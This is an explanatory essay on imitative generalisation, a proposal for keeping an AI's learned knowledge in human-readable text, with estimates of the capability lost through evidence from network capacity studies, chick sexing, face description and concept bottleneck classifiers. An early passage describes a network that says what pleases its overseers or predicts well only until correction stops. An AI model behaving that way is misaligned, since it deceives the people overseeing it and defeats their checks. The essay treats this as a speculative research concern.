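# How much capability is lost when an AI's background knowledge must be written as human-readable text

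## How written background knowledge would replace a network's own prior

Imitative generalisation is a proposal from AI safety research for systems that learn from large amounts of data but keep what they learn in a form that people can read. Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. What the network learns is stored in the weights, and people can recover only some of it by inspecting them. Under imitative generalisation, the knowledge would instead be written in a background text of facts, rules and estimates. A reader, either a person or a model, would take that text as given and make predictions from it.

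Paul Christiano (2020) set out the idea in *Learning the prior*. Beth Barnes (2021), who had worked on it with Christiano at the AI company OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The approach is attractive because people could check the written knowledge before anyone relied on it. However, a network may learn things that nobody knows how to write down, and a system that has to write everything down would lose them.

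### The prior that nobody chose

Many different rules fit any finite set of examples but disagree on other cases. A learner's prior, which is what it treats as plausible before it sees the data, determines which of these rules it learns, and so how it handles cases unlike its examples.

A neural network also has a prior, though no one writes it down. Christiano calls it "somewhat strange" because it depends on the details of training. Training might end at the weights with the smallest overall size, the weights that are easiest to reach by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error), or weights that still work when random parts of the network are switched off. In Christiano's view, none of these comes close to what a person would believe after taking in the same data. As a result, networks need more examples than they should, and they can go wrong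 under distribution shift, when the cases they must handle differ in kind from those they learned from.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) reconstructs Christiano's safety argument, which concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. A developer would like a network that answers such questions accurately, but training may instead produce one that outputs whatever would look best to its overseers. The two can score equally well on checkable questions. The second network may also be simpler, since it deals only with things people can verify, and a prior towards simple solutions would then favour it. Good prediction is useful for many goals, so a network with an unrelated goal could predict well for as long as poor predictions would lead to correction, and then stop.

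Barnes gave another reason for distrust in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Training data contain mislabelled examples. A network that models the process behind the labels will match even the wrong ones, so training will favour it over a network that models the world honestly. *Notes on Learning the Prior* calls the safety concerns behind the scheme speculative, and they rest on reasoning about what training would favour, not on experiments. The simpler concern about distribution shift does not depend on this speculation.

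### From data to text, step by step

Christiano introduces the proposal through easier cases. Let D be a set of past forecasting questions x, each paired with its known outcome y, and let D* be a set of questions about the coming years. The ordinary approach is to train a network on D and run it on D*. This baseline network's knowledge does not have to be human-readable.

If D and D* were both small, machine learning would be unnecessary, because a person could study D and use what they learned to forecast D*. If only D* were large, people could forecast a random sample of it, and a network could learn to imitate their forecasts and do the rest. The people would generalise from past to future, so the network would only have to generalise from a random sample to the rest of the same pool, which networks do well.

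The hard case is when D has billions of examples, too many for anyone to read. For this case, Christiano introduces a background text, z. In the simplest version, z is a few pages long and might contain explicit models for extrapolating trends, background assumptions and a wide range of estimates. It can also include uncertain estimates. For example, an entry might say that each carrier of a disease infects between 2 and 3 people, with every value in that range equally likely.

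People then do two jobs for a candidate z. They assume that everything in it is true and judge how probable an outcome y is for a question x, which gives P(y|x,z). They also judge how plausible the text is on its face, which gives Prior(z). Neither job requires anyone to think about more than one example at a time. The scheme picks the text, z*, that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y|x,z), with the sum running over every pair (x, y) in D.

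This is Bayes's rule in logarithms. Under that rule, the probability of a text given the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it assigned to each outcome. Multiplying these probabilities is valid if the outcomes are independent of one another once z is fixed. Logarithms turn the product into a sum without changing which text is most probable. So z* is the text that people would consider most probable if they could have updated on the whole of D. The intended role of z is somewhat ambiguous. Christiano wanted z to represent a full spread of beliefs, and Barnes told Filan that the aim was never a single best guess, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds it hard to derive anything except a single most probable text from what the two have written. A text that states its own uncertainties, like the disease estimate above, partly reconciles the two readings.

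People cannot score every candidate text against billions of examples, so networks learn to imitate their judgements. In Barnes's version, one model imitates people's plausibility scores and another imitates their predictions. People judge which of two texts is more likely, because nobody can report a log-probability for a page of prose. As the search moves on to new texts, people judge samples of those too, and both models train again. Finally, people use z* to label a random sample of D*, and another network learns from those labels to label the rest.

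The model that imitates the reader is trained to match what the reader would answer, not the true outcomes. One commenter on Christiano's post suspected that this model would store facts about the data in its own weights. Christiano replied that training would not reward this, since it rewards only imitation; a fact learned from D can improve the predictions only by entering z. The design is therefore a text bottleneck, in which everything the system learns from D has to be put into words. This lets people inspect what the system has learned, but it might also reduce its capability.

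Other commenters asked whether the strange prior has merely moved into the networks that do the imitating. Christiano answered that a network's prior does little harm when its training cases and its later cases come from the same pool. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that good average behaviour does not rule out rare catastrophes. Suppose a model trains on N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of a catastrophic answer each time. It has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme limits only average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy. He also expected an image classifier built this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with small deliberate changes that cause a wrong label. The claim for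 imitative generalisation is thus only that it would let human judgement determine how a model goes from one kind of case to another.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. Every husky in the labelled photos, D, happens to stand on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled photos, D*, stand on grass. The background text consists of labelling instructions, and two candidate texts fit D equally well. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks somewhat like a wolf. The other assigns the label "husky" to any photo with a lot of white in its lower half.

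As an invented example, suppose D holds ten photos, five of huskies on snow and five of greyhounds on grass, and a reader with either text gives probability 0.9 to the correct label on every photo. Each text then has a summed log-likelihood of 10 × ln 0.9, or −1.05, so the data favor neither. Suppose also that people who know nothing about huskies, but something about how breed names work, give the wolf-like description a prior probability of 1 in 50 and the snow rule 1 in 10,000.

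| Background text | Log-likelihood of D | Log prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" | −1.05 | −3.91 | −4.97 |
| "A husky is a photo with white in the lower half" | −1.05 | −9.21 | −10.26 |

The wolf-like description wins by 5.3 units, a ratio of 200 to 1, and the whole margin comes from the prior. For a photo from D* of a husky on grass, the reader with the winning text gives "husky" a probability of 0.9, whereas a reader with the snow rule would have given it 0.1. A baseline network trained on the same ten photos could easily have learned the snow rule, because no photo in D contradicts it and white pixels are easy to detect.

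Data can still outweigh the prior. Each photo in D of a husky on grass would multiply the odds in favour of the wolf-like text by nine (0.9 against 0.1). If people had instead favoured the snow rule by 200 to 1, three such photos would have been enough to shift the odds to the wolf-like text.

A third, more troublesome candidate simply copies the output of a big neural network. Barnes pointed out to Filan that this "hypothesis" would get excellent results on the training data. People have to give it a low prior, or the scheme will deliver the black box it was meant to replace. How low depends on how much less accurate the readable text is. Suppose that copying the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, while the wolf-like text gives it 0.9. Over ten photos the black box gains a factor of 2.6, which a sceptical prior easily outweighs. Over a thousand photos it gains a factor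 of about 10^41. The sum over D grows with every example and the prior does not, so with plenty of data even a small shortfall in accuracy lets the unreadable text win, unless the designers forbid such texts outright. A readable text that predicts much worse than a network therefore risks losing to it within the scheme as well as in the market.

### Competitiveness

Competitiveness is how close a restricted system comes to the baseline network in accuracy, training cost and running cost. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) separates the competitiveness of the training process from that of the finished system. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction between how hard a proposal is to carry out and how powerful the resulting model would be, and calls the burden that a safe method imposes an "alignment tax". Both treat competitiveness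 as part of safety, because a method that yields much weaker systems would lose out to less careful methods and so protect nobody.

Christiano sets two conditions for his proposal. Finding z must be nearly as easy as training a network directly on D, and the predictions on new cases of the same kind as those in D must be at least as good as that network's.

Christiano gave reasons to doubt that the scheme as described would meet either condition. Searching for a text might be much harder than training a network. Learning to predict what a reader would conclude from any given text might be harder than learning to predict outcomes, and doing both at once might add further difficulties. As for accuracy, a person with a few pages of notes predicts at a human level only in a weak sense, and would do worse than someone who had spent years practising on D. Christiano regarded the difficulty of training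 as a research problem for machine learning and was fairly optimistic about it. He called the accuracy condition "a central philosophical issue", because it requires predictions that go beyond explicit human reasoning while staying answerable to human judgement. He suggested letting z grow from a few pages to something like a library.

The accuracy condition is strict because it compares the systems where the baseline network is strongest. In the husky example, the two rules perform equally well on snow, and the human prior helps only on grass. A text-based system could therefore fail Christiano's condition and still make better predictions on D*. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the cases that matter differ from the training data and how much accuracy the system loses on familiar cases.

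### Where capability can be lost

Knowledge learned from the data must be put into words before it can inform the final prediction, and words may not capture all of it. Barnes considers this the biggest problem with using text. Explaining in writing how to recognise a breed of dog is probably much harder than teaching someone with a few photographs, and encoding everything a vision model has learned about images would take an extremely long text. People are at least good at vision, but Barnes is less sure how anyone would help a person follow written instructions about how proteins fold.

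The search may also fail to find a good text even if one exists. Gradient descent works because a tiny change to a weight makes a tiny change to the error, so we can use calculus to find which way to move every weight at once. Text has no such tiny changes, so a search over long texts has no gradient to follow. Barnes suggests that people could write and revise hypotheses while a model learns to imitate how they explore, which would narrow the search to texts a person might have tried.

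A labeller then has to use the text, and one who works through a written list of ear shapes and coat types may do worse than one who has seen a thousand huskies, even if every line on the list is correct. If the text is long, the labeller also has to find the lines relevant to each case. Barnes hopes to do this with amplification and debate, techniques that use AI assistants to help a person deal with material too large to read.

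The last risk is misjudging whether the text is plausible. If the people in the husky example had swapped their two priors, the snow rule would have won with the same score on the training photos. Such errors can stay hidden until the data shift. *Notes on Learning the Prior* expects a long text to be harder to judge than to use, because a prediction about one dog may need only a few relevant sentences, while the plausibility score has to cover the entire text.

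Nobody involved has claimed to have solved these problems. Barnes describes imitative generalisation as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and in the interview with Filan she said she did not think she and her colleagues had "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", although the direction seemed right to her. Christiano was more hopeful in 2020, but granted that his post was far from a convincing argument that the scheme is feasible. He later commented under the post that, for the scheme to be competitive, z seemingly "has to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". Barnes likewise saw the main difficulty as finding a way to write knowledge down that is about as easy to optimise as a big network and that a person can still understand.

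## What text can express, and how long it would have to be

Text can be as detailed as anyone likes. A trained network is a long table of numbers with a short program for combining them, and a person could print both, so text can express anything a network can. If English lacks a word for some pattern in photographs or proteins, a writer can define one, then use it to define further terms, layer by layer. This layering saves a lot of space. For example, if each of ten definitions uses the term below it twice, the top term stands for 1,024 uses of the bottom one.

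Christiano thinks that if amplification or debate can work at all, then text is in some sense "universal", and requiring z to be text is not a crazy restriction. But he allows that complex beliefs might need a text many orders of magnitude larger than the network that makes the predictions. He therefore pictures z as a tree rather than one flat string of words. In this tree, slightly simpler objects explain each complex object, down to something a person can read directly.

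The argument shows that a suitable string of characters exists, but it doesn't establish how long the string is or whether anyone could understand it.

### Counting the words

A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. English carries little information per character because a reader can often guess what comes next. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated about 1 bit per character, according to *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026). Each character would carry 4.8 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely. Zhong and colleagues also measured how well a modern language model predicts 925 short stories and found an average of 3.7 bits per token (a word or part of a word, typically three or four characters long), which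 agrees with Shannon's estimate.

At 1 bit per character and 6 characters per word, including the space, a word carries 6 bits, so the network's 112 billion bits would take almost 19 billion words to write out. Reading them at 250 words a minute without stopping would take about 142 years. The text has to be this long because, at 1 bit per character, there are only about 2^n natural English texts of n characters. With fewer than 112 billion characters, there would not be enough different texts to give every possible setting of the weights its own.

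The rate of 1 bit per character may be too high for a very long text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used four language models to measure how much more predictable English becomes with more preceding text. Predictability was still rising at about 10,000 characters of preceding text. Under one explanation they consider, the rate would be below half a bit per character, and the 19 billion words would become more than 37 billion. Poems carried more information per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles, so the rate also depends on the style of writing.

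The figure of 16 bits per weight makes a bigger difference. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much small language models store when trained on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no pattern, so a network can predict them only by storing them. The paper calculates the amount stored as the total information in the strings minus what someone with the trained network would still need to reconstruct them. This amount rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Changing from 16-bit to 32-bit weights would double the length of a printout, but it raised storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Most of the digits in a weight therefore hold no information about the data, and a background text could leave them out.

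Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage of knowledge instead of random strings. They invented people with birth dates, universities, employers and so on, trained networks on short biographies of them, and used the networks' accuracy to calculate the minimum information that the weights must contain. This came to 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduced the 2-bit figure to 0.7 bits. Adding seven parts of junk to one part of useful text reduced the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times.

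The method matters as well. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the approach of Morris and colleagues to another family of small networks, which had to memorise random labels, and reports only 0.78 bits per weight. For a network with 7 billion weights, the various estimates give these lengths:

| What the text has to hold | Bits | Words, at 6 bits per word | Years of non-stop reading |
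|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 bits of every weight | 112 billion | 18.7 billion | 142 |
| 3.6 bits per weight (random strings) | 25.2 billion | 4.2 billion | 32 |
| 2 bits per weight (invented biographies) | 14 billion | 2.3 billion | 18 |
| 0.78 bits per weight (random labels) | 5.5 billion | 0.9 billion | 7 |

However, 6 bits per word overstates how much knowledge text holds, because it counts everything a reader cannot predict, including phrasing as well as facts. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biographies takes 54 words to give a woman's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They drew these from 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, and the employer determined the place of work. Specifying one choice from each list takes about 47 bits, so the biography holds less than 1 bit of fact per word. Specifying which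 of 50 templates each of the six sentences uses, and the order of the sentences, takes another 43 bits. A terse entry such as "Anya Briar Forger: 2 October 1996, Princeton, MIT, Communications, Meta" holds the same 47 bits of fact in ten words, or nearly 5 bits per word.

Ordinary prose is much closer in density to the biography than to the terse entry. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together, about 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word. If this rough guess is right, the 14 billion bits in a well-trained network of 7 billion weights would fill more than 20.5 billion words of ordinary reference prose, which would take over 156 years to read. Writing the knowledge as ordinary prose therefore makes the text at least eight times longer, which cancels the eightfold reduction from counting only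 the stored knowledge.

Text can record separate facts, such as a birth date, as directly as a network can, and more easily. Wikidata, a public database, already holds its facts in a form that people can read. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a network would need about a trillion weights to memorise them all.

Prediction also depends on general patterns, and the capacity estimates could be too high or too low for these. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on ordinary text, the networks memorised examples until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that many examples share. A pattern can be far shorter than the examples it covers. A law of physics, for instance, may take a single line. A background text that kept only the patterns might therefore need far fewer words than the table gives. But if the patterns have no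 short description in English, it might need far more.

### Text that nobody can judge

The easiest way to turn a network into text is to print its weights. Someone who read 250 entries a minute would finish a printout of seven billion weights in 53 years, much sooner than they would finish 19 billion words of English. But a person could do neither of the jobs that imitative generalisation requires. To predict a label, they would have to carry out the network's calculation by hand, which would take about 2,200 years if each weight enters only one multiplication and each multiplication takes ten seconds. To judge the text's plausibility, they would have to decide whether a weight of 0.037 is more believable than one of −0.037, and they would have no basis for deciding. The printout is therefore not legible, which is a problem for the proposal given Christiano's later view that z may have to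 resemble a network's weights.

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes describes a less obvious failure. Suppose a blind person has to label photographs of dogs using only written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to compute edges and other low-level features pixel by pixel. An edge is a place where brightness changes sharply, so the basic step is to subtract one pixel's brightness from its neighbour's. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 100,000 pairs of neighbouring pixels. At five seconds per subtraction, the person would work for 139 hours to produce a map of edges, and would still have to identify any ears, tails or fur.

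Unlike the entries in the printout, each line of these instructions would make sense to anyone, such as "subtract the brightness of the left pixel from that of the right pixel". But a person reading thousands of such lines could not tell whether they pick out a husky or a patch of snow, so could not judge the text as a whole. Layered definitions help only in part. Defining "edge" once and reusing the word shortens the text, but the blind person still has to do every subtraction. A new term also helps readers judge the text only if it means something to them, as "pointed ear" does. An exact definition like "pattern 4,117, a weighted sum of 900 other patterns" would not help them do that.

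With proteins, sighted people may be in much the same position as the blind labeller. AlphaFold is a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Barnes told Filan that it would be "horribly inefficient" to represent everything in it as text, and that people would have no idea what was going on.

A text can also fail by being too short. The black-box candidate from the husky example is one line, "believe this network". Anyone can understand it, and its predictions can be perfect, but it explains nothing because everything that produces the answers lies outside the text. Counting the network as part of the text would add 112 billion bits. If the network is left out, the text is very short but contains nothing to judge, so a preference for short texts would make the problem worse. Barnes wanted a way of representing knowledge in which a text that shows people any of the network's structure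 would rank above one that only tells them to trust it. She told Filan that this seemed "sort of doable, but it's very confusing".

### Length depends on the reader

A description written for sighted people doesn't need to explain how to detect edges. Barnes describes a husky in ten words, or about 60 bits, as "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". The description relies on the reader already knowing what a wolf looks like.

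Barnes notes that the task would still be fairly straightforward in theory, but trickier in practice, if her labellers had never seen a dog. Conveying the same knowledge about huskies might take ten words for a reader who knows wolves, a few pages for one who has never seen a dog, and a manual of image processing for one who cannot see.

Kolmogorov complexity, which Morris and colleagues use to define memorisation, makes this dependence exact. The complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that produces x on a given computer. The conditional complexity K(x|r) is the length of the shortest such program when the computer can also consult r. Morris and colleagues give the example of a network asked "What is 2^100?" The answer has 31 digits, but a network that can do arithmetic does not need to store them. For a background text, r is everything the reader already knows, and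 the text only has to supply the rest.

A defender of text can turn this to advantage. A writer could begin by teaching the reader the missing concepts, and everything after that could be as short as it would be for an expert. If a course of lessons L brings a novice with knowledge r₁ up to an expert's knowledge r₂, then, apart from a small constant,

K(x|r₁) ≤ K(x|r₂) + length of L.

L is counted only once, no matter how many topics follow. This works well for a subject like tax law, which people already teach through text. Lessons for eyesight, though, would have to do what the visual system does, so they would amount to the pixel-by-pixel manual again.

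The 19 billion words are therefore an overestimate for everyday subjects. A network that classifies photographs has to store a great deal about edges, fur and shadows, but a text for sighted readers can leave out what they already know about these. It can leave out much less on subjects where people have few concepts of their own. A language model could also serve as the reader, and it would need only short texts on the many subjects it already covers. But much of the knowledge behind its predictions would then be in its weights, where people cannot read it.

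### Written instructions for grid puzzles

Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, tested how much people can convey through text when they share the relevant concepts. They used 400 puzzles from François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

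One participant, the describer, saw the example pairs and wrote down what to expect in the input, how large the output grid should be and how to produce it. The describer then had to solve the puzzle, and the researchers discarded the instructions of anyone who failed. Another participant, the builder, received the instructions and a new grid but none of the examples, and so had to rely on the text alone, much like the reader in imitative generalisation. The researchers recruited 373 people online and analysed the results of 323, excluding 50 who did not complete the task.

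For 354 of the 400 puzzles, or 88 per cent, at least one set of instructions enabled a builder to produce the right grid. This is a best case, since builders succeeded only about half the time on average. Describers could also read earlier instructions that had passed the check, and an algorithm decided which puzzles and instructions needed more attempts. So a workable text usually exists and people can find one, although a typical text may fail. Some of the other 46 puzzles may have been too hard for the describers, so those failures do not show that text is inadequate.

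The successful instructions used only 642 different words, with colours, numbers and pronouns each grouped together. The researchers labelled 532 phrases by hand and found roughly equal numbers of direct instructions, remarks about which ideas were relevant, and checks that let builders see whether they had understood correctly. This mix was not much like a computer program. The describers seem to have expected misunderstandings and used some of their words to prevent them. A legible background text would probably need similar help for its readers, making it longer than a bare statement of its rules.

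The same instructions were almost useless to a reader without human concepts. Acquaviva and colleagues built a programming language with 103 basic operations, drawn loosely from the ideas in the instructions, and trained a system to turn the instructions into programs. From the instructions alone, it solved at most 1 of 183 test puzzles. When it could also check its programs against the example grids, it solved up to 22. Language models have since become much better at reading, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. But it shows how much the describers relied on the builders' existing knowledge.

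ARC is a favourable case for text because its puzzles draw on basic concepts, such as objects and contact between them, that people already have words for. Each answer also follows from a single exact rule, so a describer who has found the rule can state all of it.

Much of what a network learns is statistical regularity, in which many weak clues each shift the odds a little. Suppose there are 1,001 independent clues to which of two breeds a photograph shows, and each clue points to the right breed 52 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all the clues is right about 90 per cent of the time, but a vote of just 11 is right only about 55 per cent of the time. A written summary that names only a few clues therefore loses nearly all of the skill, whereas a one-sentence summary of a grid puzzle can be complete.

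The grid experiment did not test knowledge of this kind. Text could still list all 1,001 clues, and a person could check them one at a time if each had a familiar name. But if the clues had no names, and people could not learn to recognise them from definitions, the list would be no easier to judge than a printout of weights.

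## Whether perceptual skill can be put into words

Perception seems to rely on many clues that have no names. People recognise a friend's face or a breed of dog at a glance, but usually cannot say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, skill that people can use but cannot fully describe. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes raises a similar worry about labellers who work from a background text. She writes that having them look for features that words can describe "may not be competitive with non-verbal, unconscious pattern-recognition".

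A skill may be explainable in writing even if experts cannot explain it. Someone else might find an explanation by studying the experts' decisions, or a search over candidate texts might find one. A better test than asking experts is to give novices a written explanation and compare their performance with that of experts.

### Sorting chicks

Egg producers want to sort chicks by sex within hours of hatching so they don't waste feed on males. The visible difference is in a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, inside the chick's vent. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide. They look at the chick and see that it is male or female.

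In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professional chick sexers. On average, they put their best accuracy at 99.4 per cent, at a speed of about 960 birds an hour. They said they took about 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent and between two and six years to reach their best, while sorting roughly a million birds a year. They had learned by sorting live chicks while experts checked the results.

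Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to find the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of 18 pictures. He and Margaret Shiffrar then watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each picture. Comparing the circled areas, they saw that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They wrote a one-page sheet explaining where to find the bead and that it looks round in males, like a ball or a watermelon, and flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree, in females.

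Thirty-six students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing sorted the 18 pictures twice, and half of them read the sheet in between, which took about a minute. The readers improved from 60.5 to 84 per cent, while the others fell from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72 per cent on the same pictures. The correlation between the readers' and the professionals' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which means the two groups' difficulties had become more alike.

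This is strong evidence against treating a skill as inexpressible just because experts cannot express it. However, the novices beat the professionals on a task somewhat different from the professionals' usual work. The pictures showed many rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type is, the professionals' score rose to 84.1 per cent and the novices' to 89.8 per cent, both still far below 99 per cent. A sexer can also press on the bead of a live chick and watch it change shape, which a picture doesn't allow.

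The last few points of accuracy matter a lot in this trade. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer who was right 99.4 per cent of the time would earn 78 cents per hundred birds, but one right 89.8 per cent of the time would owe the hatchery $2.67. Sexers spent most of their later years of learning on rare types where the usual contrast is hard to see. One sexer knew of 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. A text could describe them all, but it would have to be a long catalogue.

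Biederman and Shiffrar also explain why such a short rule worked. A convex shape looks convex from almost any angle, and people easily notice either-or contrasts like this. They are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature, and they find it very hard to learn rules that combine several independent features. Written instructions should therefore work best when one either-or contrast settles most cases and the reader only needs to know where to look. Biederman and Shiffrar accept that some categories may have no such contrast, so people must match many cues at once. A neural network is likely to have its biggest advantage in those categories.

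Finding the rule was much harder than using it. People had kept chickens for centuries and had good economic reasons to sex chicks early, but no one found a visible difference to go by until Japanese researchers did in the late 1920s.

### Describing a face

Describing something in words can make it harder to recognise later, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Some participants later spent five minutes describing the robber, while others did an unrelated writing task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. When the description came 20 minutes after the video, 39 per cent of the describers chose correctly, compared with 64 per cent of the others.

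Later studies cast doubt on the size of the effect, so a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment following a plan fixed in advance. According to *Registered Replication Report* (2014), describing the robber reduced correct choices by 16 percentage points when people wrote after a 20-minute delay, but by only 4 points when they wrote straight after the video. In the version without the delay, 10 of 31 laboratories found that people who described the robber did better, as Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes report in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*.

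Those line-ups always included the robber, so the describers might have picked him less often only because they had become more reluctant to choose anyone. Wilson and colleagues therefore added line-ups without him. With the delay, 38 per cent of describers picked the robber when he was present, compared with 62 per cent of people who had not described him. The describers also picked slightly fewer innocent people, so they were more cautious, but they were also less accurate on a measure that separates accuracy from caution. Without the delay, there was no reliable difference on that measure. The delayed descriptions contained fewer of the details that distinguished the robber from the other men, and the describers may then have relied on their own vague wording.

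Verbal overshadowing affects people who write descriptions of what they have seen, whereas a labeller in imitative generalisation has to read a description. Wilson and colleagues also tested readers. They gave 128 students who had not seen the video one description each and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. Students succeeded 14 per cent of the time with an immediate description and 3 per cent with a delayed one. In the replications, people who had watched the video and described nothing succeeded about 55 per cent of the time.

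The gap is large, but the test had only 63 readers, and 14 per cent of them is nine people. The test also used randomly chosen descriptions by untrained people, who wrote from memory and did not know which other faces they had to rule out. Biederman and Shiffrar instead compared male and female chicks side by side and wrote down only what distinguished them. A search for a background text would work more like this, since it would score each text by how well it distinguishes the cases. The robbery results are therefore evidence about the descriptions people ordinarily write, and much weaker evidence about the best description of a face.

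### Image classifiers that use named concepts

Researchers in computer vision have tested Barnes's remark on a larger scale with concept bottleneck models. One network turns an image into scores for named concepts, such as "curved beak", and a classifier then predicts the label from those scores. Any knowledge that the concepts do not cover should be lost, so the drop in accuracy should measure how much that knowledge contributed.

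Unlike imitative generalisation, this design leaves the ability to recognise features such as beaks in the weights of the network that scores the concepts. The models therefore test whether features that people can name are enough to predict a label, but not whether words could teach anyone to see those features. This is a fair test for sighted labellers, because they can already see.

Koh and colleagues established the approach in 2020 using CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Human annotators had marked 312 attributes in each photograph, and Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 concepts. *Language in a Bottle* (2023) used no human annotators. A language model proposed the concepts, and a vision-language model, which learns to match images with text, scored them.

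Comparing accuracy figures from different papers can be misleading. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) cites 81.0 per cent for the *Language in a Bottle* method on the CUB bird dataset. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) lists 66.8 per cent for the same method and dataset, but with an older type of image network. The choice of image network can evidently matter more than the restriction to words. Measuring how much accuracy the restriction loses therefore requires comparing a restricted and an unrestricted classifier that use the same network.

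Tapli and colleagues compared an unrestricted classifier, which uses the image network's output directly, with a restricted one, which has to go through concepts that the language model GPT-3 generated from the class names. The restricted classifier is trained partly to imitate the unrestricted one. ImageNet100 contains 100 kinds of object, and Places365 contains 365 kinds of scene.

| Images | Image network | Model that scores the concepts | Unrestricted accuracy | Accuracy through concepts | Gap in points |
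|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 91.3% | 85.5% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 91.3% | 90.1% | 1.2 |
| ImageNet100 | Perception Encoder | SigLIP | 96.6% | 96.1% | 0.4 |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 47.3% | 35.4% | 11.9 |

With current models, the gap on everyday objects is less than half a point. When the same pair of models is tested on both, the gap on scenes is about twice as large as on objects, and the restricted classifier loses a quarter of its accuracy on scenes. This may be because a scene depends on the overall arrangement of many things, which is hard to describe with a list of concepts, or because GPT-3 proposed a poor list.

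### Information that the names do not cover

The gap measures how much is lost by using words only if the classifier relies on what the concepts mean, and often it does not. A concept score is a number, and its decimals can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a network gives "curved beak" a score of 0.71 for one species and 0.73 for another. A person would read both as "probably curved", but a classifier can learn to tell the species apart by the difference. Two scores with two decimal places have over 10,000 possible combinations, more than enough to give each of 200 species its own code.

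In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the accuracy on birds comes from leakage. They first trained classifiers using only the human annotators' yes-or-no marks for each photograph, not the photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5 per cent of the time, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is over 70 per cent. They then examined an ordinary concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, both trained on the same marks. The concept embedding model keeps a hidden list of numbers alongside each score, which the final classifier can also read.

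| What the species prediction uses | Concept embedding model | Ordinary concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available to the model | 67.5% | 58.2% |
| Concept scores only | 52.2% | 57.2% |
| Concept scores rounded to yes or no | 38.8% | 52.1% |

For the concept embedding model, removing the hidden numbers and the decimals lowers accuracy almost to the level of the human marks. The ordinary model stays well above that level even after rounding, because information can also leak through yes-or-no answers. If a network recognises a species from the bird as a whole, it can fill in the concepts typical of that species, including ones the photograph doesn't show.

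The usual way of training on CUB encourages this. Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels. These shared labels match what annotators saw in the individual photographs only 82 per cent of the time. Both models that Saralajew and colleagues tested match the shared labels about 95 per cent of the time, which they could not do if they reported only what was visible.

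Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that each concept describes. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area, but the predicted species changed in 19.4 per cent of cases. Someone inspecting the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of what had changed the prediction.

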